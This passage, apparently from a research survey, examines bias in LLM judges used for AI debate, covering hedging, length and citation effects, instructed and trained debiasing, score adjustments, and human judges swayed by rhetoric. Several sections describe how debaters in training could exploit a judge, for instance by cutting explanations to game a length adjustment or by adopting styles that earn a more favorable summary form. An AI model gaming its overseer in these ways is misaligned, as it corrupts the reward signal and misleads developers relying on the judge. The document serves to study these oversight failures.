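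*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the standard benchmark for how judges react to hedging, though the judges it tested are now old. EMBER adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am certain" to answers without changing what they claim. In one half of the benchmark, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a single candidate, and decides whether the candidate is correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers written by GPT-4 when they were plain, 91.2% when they expressed certainty and 73.7% when they expressed doubt. For Llama-3-8B, the same three figures were 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. In the other half, the judge picks between a correct and an incorrect answer. Hedging only the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-70B's from 88.5% to 72.0%. Hedging hardly affected human raters on the single-answer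 task, where their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

The paper's breakdown by question set contradicts its claim that GPT-4-turbo was an exception that leaned towards hedged answers. Of GPT-4's correct answers, GPT-4-turbo accepted 84.5% of the plain ones and 81.0% of the hedged ones on one set, and 98.0% and 95.1% on the other. The summary table seems to swap the figures for correct and incorrect answers in GPT-4-turbo's row. If so, all five judges marked down hedged answers.

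A year later, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same bias in simulated hiring, where models rated hedged interview answers below confident ones with identical technical content. Newer judges seem to resist confident wording better, at least on questions of fact. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested three models on pairs of answers in which the wrong one was assertive and the right one hedged. Without any warning, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. These models probably knew many of the answers already, whereas a debate judge often doesn't, so wording could sway it more.

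Stronger judges also react less to padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the larger MiniMax models. Some recent judges strongly prefer answers without padding. When Zhao and colleagues padded one of two equivalent answers with empty text, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the unpadded one in 92.2% to 99.8% of comparisons, before being given any instruction about length. These judges have no bias toward padding for a warning against long answers to correct.

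### Why one instruction can help one judge and harm another

Suppose the right weight for a longer answer is odds of 1.2 to 1 in its favour (the numbers are invented). Judge A gives it 2 to 1 in favour, and judge B gives it 1.2 to 1 against. The developer adds a warning about length that halves both judges' odds in favour of the longer answer. Judge A moves to even odds, which is closer to the right weight. Judge B moves to 2.4 to 1 against, so it has overcorrected badly.

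If judges obeyed "ignore length" literally, both would go to even odds and neither would penalise length. In practice they don't obey so exactly, and a prompt's effect can depend on the format of the task. The EMBER experimenters gave Llama-3-70B one extra sentence: "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." When the judge compared two answers, the accuracy it lost to hedging in the correct one fell from 16.5 to 14.2 percentage points. When it assessed single correct answers, the loss grew from 3.0 to 4.3 points. These changes are small, but when the same judge was asked to reason step by step, the loss fell to 7.7 points in comparisons and rose to 13.6 points on single answers. The comparison format resembles assigned-sides debate and the single-answer format resembles proposer-critic debate, so a developer who tests a prompt under one protocol can't assume that it works under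 the other.

Prompts also change biases that they never mention. None of the strategies in *Judging the Judges* tells the judge to ignore presentation. In the most elaborate one, the judge reasons step by step and scores five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. The judge then repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table gives each judge's results with and without this strategy. MT-Bench contains ordinary questions with human votes, while LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with one that is only superficially attractive.

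| Judge | Lean towards longer answers | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Agreement with people on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 → +0.56 | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.32 | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.36 | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.28 | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% |

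GPT-4o, which had been neutral about length, came to prefer longer answers about as strongly as Gemini Flash had at the start. A judge that scores completeness may well give some credit for padding. On MT-Bench, the gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On LLMBar, the same strategy lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points. Ties explain much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that declares a tie when its verdicts conflict is sometimes right. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. Swapping the order of the answers without the other changes lowered LLMBar accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning by itself did not lower any judge's agreement with people on either benchmark.

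Warnings that name one bias have helped most where judges were least accurate. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* attached fabricated citations to wrong answers and then warned the judges about citations. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4. All three judges already scored above 91% when the bias was formatting, and a warning about it lowered each judge's accuracy by two to four answers out of 500, which could be chance.

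Warning the judge beforehand helped more with fake citations than asking it to look for bias after its verdict. Of 106 pairs that Opus 4.6 had misjudged, the warning fixed 62 and the later review fixed 28. In the review, the model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still called its original judgment unbiased.

None of this rules out overcorrection, because in the citation, confidence and formatting pairs the cue is always on the wrong answer.

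A one-way push is also a poor fit for some judges. When *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* added biasing cues to answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. That is 675 changed verdicts out of 4,504, but a net loss of only 93 correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the effect.

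The developer also cannot assume that an opposite prompt undoes an earlier one. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), when most of the examples in a judge's prompt were accepted answers, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. When the same share of examples were rejected answers, its acceptance rate was in line with people's.

### TraceJudgeBench

A judge can also stop favouring a cue and lose something else in the process. Zhao and colleagues built TraceJudgeBench to find out whether judges that have been told to disregard citations can still tell a better answer from a worse one. Failing to do so, where the judge could before, is resolution loss. The judge compares two answers and may choose either or declare a tie. One answer is plain, and the other displays source titles, sentence numbers, blocks of evidence or similar material. The pairs come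 in four main kinds:

- **Equivalent pairs.** Both answers have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, both say yes on the same evidence, and one repeats that evidence in a citation block. There are 200 such pairs from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 200 from FinQA, which tests financial calculations.
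- **Clear conflicts.** One answer is correct and the other wrong. In the main version the cited answer is the wrong one, and in the reverse version it is the correct one.
- **Moderate gaps.** Both final answers are correct, but the cited one leaves out a step. Asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, both say Coahuila, Mexico. The cited answer gives evidence about a group called the Mascogos without the fact that connects them to the Black Seminoles.
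- **Soft gaps.** Both answers are correct and use the same main evidence, but the plain one is slightly more specific.

Two annotators compared the answers without knowing which verdict the designers expected. On the 100 moderate pairs from HotpotQA, they agreed every time and chose the plain answer in 91. On the 100 soft pairs, both chose the plain answer in only one, and at least one annotator called a tie in 96. A tie is therefore usually a mistake on a moderate pair but reasonable on most soft pairs.

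The judges received five instructions of increasing strictness. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer on the moderate HotpotQA pairs. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: choose the better answer overall | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
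| L1: don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| L2: ignore citation format, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| L3: judge correctness first, then completeness of support or specific reasoning, never presentation | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 43.0% |
| L4: tie if both final answers are equally correct, even if one is better supported | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 52.0% |

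The bias these instructions target is real. On equivalent HotpotQA pairs at L0, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. Source labels seem to matter most. GPT-5.5 chose an answer with only source titles added over the plain one 58.8% of the time, but when only evidence text was added, it chose the plain answer 83.8% of the time. Under the strict instruction, all three judges called every equivalent pair a tie, so a developer who tested only these pairs would conclude that the instruction had worked perfectly.

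But even at L0, the judges almost never preferred the worse answer on moderate pairs. Their bias toward citations decided cases where the answers were nearly equal, but it didn't outweigh a missing step. On moderate pairs, the stricter instructions could therefore correct almost no errors, but they could introduce new ones.

L3 is the most informative level because it explicitly tells the judge to break ties by completeness of support. GPT-5.5 did so, but Claude called ties in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57.0%. Claude tied on 42 of the 100 pairs in at least one of the two orders. These included roughly 5 of the 9 pairs that human annotators had called ties and 37 of the 91 that they had not, so Claude's ties were only a weak sign of equal quality.

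GPT-5.5's fall to 2.0% at L4 is less meaningful, though it looks more dramatic, because L4 instructs the judge to declare a tie whenever the final answers are equally correct, and GPT-5.5 followed that instruction. Zhao and colleagues treat L4 as a stress test and don't recommend it.

Much milder wording may be enough. On the soft pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse cited answer 50.5% of the time at L0, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10.0%. L1 reduced all three rates to zero and lowered these judges' scores on moderate pairs by at most 3 points. L2 and L3 could not improve on zero, and they lowered Claude's and DeepSeek's scores on moderate pairs much more. The published results for equivalent pairs, where the preference for citations was strongest, do not include L1, so its success on soft pairs may not extend to them.

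The loss also depends on the task. On 50 FinQA pairs in which the cited answer omits a step of the calculation, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time at L3, while DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek did better than Claude at L3. Rewording L2 and L3 without changing their meaning made little difference to Claude on FinQA (91% to 95%), but a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties. A developer writing such a prompt should therefore state which differences in reasoning still count.

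### Separating the record from the verdict

Zhao and colleagues' remedy splits judging into two model calls. In the first, the model reads both answers and fills in a fixed form for each that lists the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The forms leave out source titles, citation marks and other presentation details. In the second, the model receives only the question and the two forms, and picks the better answer or declares a tie.

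With this procedure, the five judges chose the better answer on 96.5% to 100.0% of moderate comparisons, and the three commercial judges still tied on every equivalent pair. The form has to record the quality of support, because an earlier version that kept only what mattered for correctness could remove the bias but lose the differences between the answers in moderate pairs.

The two-step procedure uses roughly four times as many tokens as a single verdict and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or about $19 to $22 per thousand comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. This may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but training debaters can require many thousands of verdicts. The procedure can also introduce errors. In one comparison of complete cited answers with complete plain ones, DeepSeek chose the cited answer 4 times in 400 under the ordinary prompt and 23 times under the two-step procedure.

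Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another, less flattering explanation for the high recovery rate. The first call has to list missing support, which is what makes one answer worse in a moderate pair, so it may already have judged the answers before the second call compares the forms. Their results can't show whether the recovery comes from dividing the task well or from the first call passing its verdict along in the form.

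In a debate, the first call would still see each argument's original style when filling in the form. It might find more "supporting facts" in a confident argument than in a hesitant one, and debaters could then learn to write in whatever style gets them a more favorable form. Letting each debater challenge the form about its own argument before the second call sees it might help, but nobody has tested this in the work described here.

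### What carries over to debate

In every moderate pair, the better answer is the plain one, so a judge that counted citations against an answer would score well. TraceJudgeBench's main result therefore can't show whether instructed judges do this. The judges declared ties instead. The instructions seem to have raised the difference in quality that a judge requires before it names a winner, and this hurt answers that had no citations.

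The reverse conflicts, where the cited answer is correct and the plain one is wrong, are the natural place to look for such a penalty. Zhao and colleagues write that the commercial judges mostly kept high accuracy on both kinds of conflict, but they leave the rates for the reverse kind to a supplementary file. Their headline figure of at least 93.0% on clear conflicts comes from the two-step procedure on pairs whose plain answer was correct (97.7% for GPT-5.5, 98.0% for Claude, 93.0% for DeepSeek), so it doesn't cover L4 or well-cited correct answers. The figures printed in the paper therefore don't rule out a penalty.

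Both answers in a moderate pair are also correct, whereas an assigned-sides debate sets a correct answer against an incorrect one. When the judge can check the answers itself, a debate is more like a clear conflict, and resolution loss may do little harm. But developers want debate for questions the judge can't check. For those questions, the judge may have to notice that one side's argument skips a step, and Claude and Gemma often stopped acting on that kind of difference at L3.

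Many debate protocols don't allow ties, and how forcing a choice would change these results depends on how the judge chooses. If the judge still slightly prefers the better answer but called a tie anyway, forcing a verdict would recover the lost accuracy. If it chooses at random, Claude at L3 would be right in about 86% of comparisons (71.5% + 28.5%/2) and GPT-5.5 at L4 in 51%. If it relies on another cue, such as which argument came first, the ties would become consistent errors, which debaters can learn to exploit. In the pairwise half of EMBER, which forbade ties, the effect of hedging appeared as wrong verdicts. Running each debate in both orders and averaging the results would cancel a preference for position, but not one for length or tone.

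Even random tie-breaking weakens training. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, at Claude's L3 rate the better argument would earn 0.86 on average and the worse one 0.14, compared with 1 and 0 before the instruction. At GPT-5.5's L4 rate, they would earn 0.51 and 0.49, so a debater would gain almost nothing by supplying the missing step.

In a proposer-critic debate, the judge evaluates one answer rather than comparing two, so when it can't tell whether the support is good enough, it falls back on its default. If its default is to reject, the same reduced ability to tell good support from bad leads it to reject correct answers.

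## Training an AI judge or adjusting its scores

Instead of telling the judge to ignore a cue, a developer can train the judge not to favor it or correct the judge's scores afterwards. Both methods require the developer to know how the cue relates to correctness. If the training pairs or the adjustment don't match that relation, the judge overcorrects.

### How training pairs can teach distrust of a style

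To train a judge to disregard confidence, a developer collects questions with known answers and, for each, writes one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. A language model then rewrites the arguments so that one sounds confident and the other hesitant. The developer labels each pair by which answer is correct and trains the judge until its verdicts match the labels.

The developer has to decide which argument gets the confident wording. The obvious choice is the wrong one, because a judge that trusts confidence makes its mistakes there. An invented training set of this kind might look like this:

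| Question | Correct argument | Wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Do fingernails grow after death? | Probably not. I think the skin draws back. | Yes, beyond any doubt. |
| Is Venus hotter than Mercury? | It may be, since its atmosphere traps heat. | Certainly not. Mercury is closer to the Sun. |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | I believe the capital is Canberra. | Unquestionably. |
| Is a tomato botanically a fruit? | It seems so, because it holds the seeds. | Absolutely not. |

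A judge can get all four right by always choosing the hesitant argument, without knowing anything about Venus or tomatoes.

Training would reinforce this rule, as a simple example shows. Suppose the judge compares the content of the two arguments and then adds b to the score of a confident one. Let m be the log-odds the judge assigns to the correct argument. A common training method reduces the loss ln(1 + e^−m), which is small when the judge strongly favours the correct argument. If the content favours the correct argument by 0.5 and the wrong argument is the confident one, then m = 0.5 − b. The loss is 0.47 with b = 0 and 0.03 with b = −3. Lowering b further always reduces the loss on these pairs, so training does little to improve how the judge reads the content. If the judge with b = −3 then sees a confident correct argument against a hesitant wrong one, m is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and it gives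 the correct argument a probability of about 8%.

The developer then adds a copy of each pair with the same answers but the confident and hesitant wording swapped. The correct argument about fingernails becomes "Certainly not, the skin draws back", and the wrong one becomes "Perhaps they do". Always choosing the hesitant argument now gets four of the eight pairs right. The average loss at b = −3 is (0.03 + 2.58)/2 = 1.30. The best value of b is 0, where the loss is 0.47. After that, the judge can reduce its loss only by assessing the content better.

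A proposer-critic judge sees one answer at a time, so its training set needs equal numbers of confident correct, hesitant correct, confident wrong and hesitant wrong answers.

With equal numbers, the judge learns to give the cue no weight, which is slightly too little if the cue is correlated with correctness. In the earlier example, where 60% of correct arguments and 40% of wrong ones were confident, a confident argument facing a hesitant one is right 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. To teach the judge the warranted weight, a developer would keep the mixed pairs at 69 to 31. Frankel and Kartik's argument about faking is a reason to stay closer to equal numbers.

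### Training on JudgeBiasBench's biases

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced the benchmark JudgeBiasBench and also trained judges to resist the biases it measures. In the style pairs, the experimenters deliberately added the cue only to worse answers. They took ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, left the better answer unchanged, and had GPT-4o write another worse answer that contained a subtle error and displayed the cue prominently. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material. In one discarded case, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the supposedly worse answer, with its added formatting, turned out to be a useful guide to debating. Two PhD students checked 100 of the remaining pairs. They found the intended cue in 87 and agreed that the better answer was still better in 96.

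The main judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. During reinforcement learning, it then judged each pair four times, earning 1 for each verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise, minus 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. Most of the drop in the judge's susceptibility came from reinforcement learning, since imitation alone hardly changed it. The experimenters also trained scoring models, which rate each answer without seeing the other, to score the better answer above both the ordinary worse answer and the worse answers with added cues.

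The benchmark mainly measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong once a cue is added. For style cues, a model rewrites the worse answer to include the cue and the better answer to remove it.

| Judge | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Accuracy after adding cues | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen judge, trained without the cue pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
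| Qwen judge, trained with them | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen scoring model, trained without them | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen scoring model, trained with them | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Training with the cue pairs cut the losses by about half or more, and accuracy on unaltered pairs changed by about a point at most. However, the main measure can't detect overcorrection on style cues, because it only counts correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added to the worse answer. A judge that rejects every confident answer would never make that mistake.

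The two accuracy columns show that the trained judges score about 5 points higher when the cues are present. A scoring model built on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 77.2% without the cues and 83.7% with them. A judge that had become indifferent to the cues should do about equally well on both versions, whereas a judge that penalized them would produce this gap. A learned preference for the second answer can't explain the gap in the scoring models, since they see one answer at a time.

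The altered pairs may also just be easier to judge. For most cues, the experimenters kept an altered pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label, but they didn't filter the unaltered versions this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had none of this training, misjudged 727 unaltered pairs and got 291 of them right after the alteration. Separating the two explanations would require pairs in which the better answer carries the style cue, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes none.

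The ordinary pairs in the training mix give some protection, since there were four of them for every cue pair. The amount of protection depends on how often the two answers in an ordinary pair differ on the cue. Suppose 400 ordinary pairs include 100 in which only one answer is confident, and the confident answer is better in 60 of those. If the developer adds 100 pairs in which the confident answer is always worse, it is now better in 60 pairs and worse in 140, and the judge learns to penalize confidence. If the added pairs are spread over twelve biases, only about eight concern confidence, and the confident answer is still better more often than not, by 60 to 48. A developer can count these pairs for every cue before training.

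Adding more cue pairs didn't help. With two cue pairs for every four ordinary ones, the judge lost 15.1% of its correct verdicts, up from 10.8%, and with equal numbers it lost 11.9%. Agreement with the labels on RMB, a general benchmark for judges, fell from 61.6% with no cue pairs to 60.7% at the recommended ratio and 53.2% with equal numbers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes general ability as largely preserved, which is fair for the recommended ratio, although agreement on each of the four general benchmarks was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than after the same training without cue pairs.

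### A judge that reviews its own verdict

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* describes an alternative that needs no training. In self-debiasing, the judge reviews its verdict for a named bias and then decides again. This improved 20 of the 21 results across three models and seven biases. For example, on pairs with a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.2% for gpt-oss-120b and from 92.8% to 96.2% for Gemma 4. The judge doesn't need to know exactly which bias to look for. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on most of the biases when given all seven definitions as when given only the relevant one.

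The same tests included a trained alternative, RBD-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to detect four biases in other judges' verdicts. On three biases outside its training, it lowered the judges' accuracy in five of nine cases. It raised accuracy for all three judges on fabricated citations but lowered it for all three on formatting, where Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.6%. Training against some cues therefore may not carry over to others, and debaters can adopt a cue the developer never thought of.

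None of this shows whether self-debiasing overcorrects, because the citation, confidence and formatting tests always put the cue on the wrong answer. The experimenters also removed polish from the correct answers and didn't report accuracy on the unaltered ones. On the citation test, any extra suspicion of citations moves the judge towards the correct answer, and a judge that always chose the answer without citations would score 100%. Overcorrection therefore could not have shown up as an error. This weakens the experimenters' argument that "over-correction" is not what holds self-debiasing back on this test because self-debiasing doesn't turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

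The wording of the advance warnings is also one-sided. The warning about confidence includes an instruction not to penalise an answer for expressing doubt, but no matching instruction about confident answers.

### Subtracting the effect of a cue

A developer who can't retrain the judge can instead subtract the cue's estimated effect from its scores. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues adjusted an automatic benchmark's scores for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

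In a debate, the adjustment could take this form:

adjusted log-odds = judge's log-odds − b × (difference in length, in hundreds of words)

Suppose the developer estimates that b, the judge's average bonus for a hundred extra words, is 0.5. Two debaters write 300 words each, and the judge favours the first with log-odds of 1.0. Because the lengths are equal, the adjustment doesn't change this score. If the first debater cuts its argument to a single line, the judge finds it less convincing without the explanation, and the log-odds drop to 0. But the argument is now about 300 words shorter than the other, so the adjustment adds about 1.5, and the debater gets a higher score than it did with the full argument.

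Debaters in training could learn this shortcut easily, because b is an average over many arguments, while a debater can choose which words to cut. The shortcut is particularly useful for defending a wrong answer, since the missing explanation would have contained the false step. The developer can reduce the problem by using a smaller b or capping the adjustment, but this leaves some of the original length bias.

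An adjustment can also reduce accuracy when there is little bias to remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested adjustments on sets of 30 answers, each with six true or false statements about the Moon. Half the answers had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Judges had to find the five answers in which every statement was true. Adjustment raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B found from 50% to 82%. Four other biased judges improved by 20 to 27 percentage points, although only Llama and one other judge had enough data for statistical significance. Most of the stronger judges already found all five and gained nothing, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a slight bias toward the plain answers, fell from 93% to 87%. A simulated judge with no bias fell from 86% to 79%.

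### Why comparisons alone cannot separate bias from quality

In the Moon tests, the experimenters made sure that the extra clauses had nothing to do with quality. With ordinary answers, a developer sees only that the judge prefers longer ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that the judge's comparisons can't show whether the judge is biased or the longer answers are better.

The proof uses a standard model of pairwise comparison, the Bradley–Terry model, with a bonus for the cue. The probability that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is

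P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's bonus for length, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. For any number δ, the following change leaves every probability exactly as it was:

θ′ = θ + δx, c′ = c − δ

Suppose the judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1, and doesn't favor the answer it sees first. The two answers might be equally good, with the judge adding a bonus of 1 for length. The long answer might also be better by 1, with no length bonus, or worse by 1, with a bonus of 2. Repeating the comparison would measure the judge's preference more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

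Comparing more answers doesn't help either. If the quality of every long answer is raised by δ and the length bonus is lowered by δ, the changes cancel and the gap between any two answers stays the same. The developer can, however, measure the preference for the first answer by showing the same pair in both orders.

The experimenters confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts by fixing the length bonus at different values and fitting the qualities to the verdicts each time. Every value fit equally well, with a log-likelihood difference of 0.0000 nats. A difference of 3 nats would make the verdicts about 20 times as probable under one value as under another. The difference was still 0.0000 with 26 times as many comparisons.

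Software that fits this model nevertheless reports a single value for the bonus. It gets that value from an assumption in the form of a prior, a statement of what is likely before seeing any data. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to length, so the estimate is roughly

c ≈ covariance(apparent quality, x) / variance(x)

where apparent quality is θ + cx, the part that the verdicts do reveal. In other words, the software attributes to bias everything that goes with length. If longer answers really are better, the adjustment subtracts some of that real quality, and a developer who trusts the output has overcorrected without any warning from the data.

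In simulations, the adjustment stopped helping and started doing harm once the real correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setting. The threshold was higher for strongly biased judges, because removing their bias helped more.

Correcting GPT-4o-mini's judgments for length and formatting made them much more accurate on one part of the LLMBar dataset and barely changed their accuracy on another. In the first, an adversarial part, the longer answer was better 13% of the time, but the judge chose it 40% of the time. The correction raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. In the second, which contains natural pairs, the longer answer was better 56% of the time and the judge chose it 55% of the time, so there was no bias to remove, and agreement went from 94% to 93%. The experimenters fitted the correction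 to the human labels, which is why it could raise agreement in the first part without lowering it much in the second.

On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores. An adjustment made without labels caused the judge to find 43% of the best summaries instead of 52%. A similar adjustment on Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, lowered the figure from 58% to 52%.

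To measure the bonus, a developer can write the same content at two lengths. Both versions then have the same quality, so any preference the judge shows must come from length. With eight texts in two versions each, the verdicts contained 10.8 nats of evidence about the bonus, and with 40 texts they contained 172.7. For debate, a developer could write a short and a long form of each argument that make the same claims.

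This design measures how much the judge rewards length when the content is the same, but not how much it should. Subtracting the whole bonus gives length itself no weight, which is right if the judge can assess quality from the content. But when the judge can't fully assess the content, as in the debates developers most want help with, length might still provide some extra information about quality.

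### Testing an adjustment with forty trusted comparisons

If the developer can't produce two versions of each answer, they can use a few trusted labels to help decide whether to adjust the judge's scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* calls these labels anchors. Each anchor records which of two answers a person or a much stronger judge considered better. The developer ranks the answers with and without the adjustment, and uses the adjustment only if its ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the unadjusted ranking.

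The experimenters ran this test on 60 sets of answers, drawing the anchors 100 times for each set, to get 6,000 decisions for every number of anchors:

| Number of anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted when length was irrelevant to quality | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Adjusted when length reflected quality | 0% (2 decisions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best answers found when length was irrelevant | 67% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 74% |

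With ten or more anchors, the test never approved a harmful adjustment. Because the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 sets of answers, the true rate could still be as high as 6% of sets. The test was also very cautious. Even with 40 anchors, it rejected a useful adjustment 41% of the time, so judges found 76% of the best answers when always adjusting would have found 85%. (A rule that accepts ties should approve adjustments more often than this with five anchors, so the test may have been stricter in practice than its description.)

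This caution suits a developer worried about overcorrection, because rejecting an adjustment leaves the judge's original bias in place but adds no new one. The caution probably arises because few trusted comparisons bear on the decision. If an adjustment changes one verdict in ten, only about four of 40 trusted comparisons can show whether it helps. A developer could learn more from the same number of labels by labelling only pairs on which the original and adjusted rankings disagree.

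Forty anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as judging one set of 30 answers with GPT-4o-mini. If the developer reuses the decision for 100 sets, the anchors add only about 10% to the cost. But the decision is valid only while the relation between length and quality stays the same, and debaters that train against the adjusted judge will change that relation.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

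Models change from one generation to the next even without a judge to train against. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges trained on the answers of older, weaker models still work on those of newer, stronger ones. It focused on difficult mathematics problems with known solutions. The weaker models, such as Gemma-2-9B, solved 17% to 26% of them on a single attempt, and the stronger ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of answers came from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so the judge could not succeed just by recognising which model had written which answer.

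They trained three judges with three methods each. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop may mean only that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. To find out how much the training data mattered, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger models' answers, which raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The text credits the largest gain to the biggest judge, Mistral-24B, but the charts show it for the smaller Ministral-8B.)

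How much a judge gained from training on answers from newer, stronger models depended heavily on the training method. When Llama-3.1-8B learned by imitating correct judgments, it did 4.1 points worse on these answers, and training on them recovered only 0.3 points. When it learned from pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, it did 5.5 points worse, but training on the newer answers improved its score by 7.0 points.

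These figures measure whether the judges recognise correct mathematics, so they don't show whether a correction for style goes out of date at the same rate. The stronger models also hadn't trained against these judges, so a frozen judge could lose accuracy faster than in this study if debaters train against it.

Most of the judges also did worse on new questions than on questions from their training set, by as much as 10.2 points, even when the answers to the training questions were new. So a developer who tests a debiased judge on new debates about its training questions will probably overestimate how well it judges new questions.

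An existing judge can be updated with further training. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on the weaker models' answers and trained them further on the stronger models' answers. Two came within a point of judges trained only on the stronger models' answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind. However, each update needs new answers with reliable labels. These are easy to get for mathematics problems with known solutions, but for the questions that debate is meant to settle, the developer may have no way to get reliable labels other than debate.

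## Warning and training human judges

Developers who use human judges can warn them about rhetoric before a debate or train them to recognise it. How much this could help depends on how much rhetoric already sways people's verdicts.

### How far rhetoric moves people

Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, measured this with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both opened with facts that suited their case, then made their arguments, then rebutted each other. The 369 participants each read one debate without seeing the story, and earned an extra $0.50 for siding with the debater who accused the culprit.

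Four of the debates were plain. In the other 64, a language model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal. That side was correct in half of these debates. Some rewritten versions kept returning to facts from the opening (anchoring). Others used legal and forensic jargon, fallacies such as false dilemmas, or many more words.

The average shift towards the rewritten side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices were 11.1 points for extra length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that they differed, so a developer can't use them to choose which device to warn judges about. The length and fallacy estimates also reflect differences in content, since the wordier side got an additional supporting reason and a fallacy is a flaw in the reasoning.

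Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge, and the same devices would probably have a smaller effect without this screening. But debater training selects for whatever works much more strongly than this screening did.

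The 8.6-point average also hides an odd difference between first and second speakers. The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when its own side had the rewritten text and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the average is half that gap. In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8%. Taken literally, these figures mean that rhetoric didn't help first speakers but helped second speakers a great deal. Only 72 people read the plain debates, so some of this may be chance.

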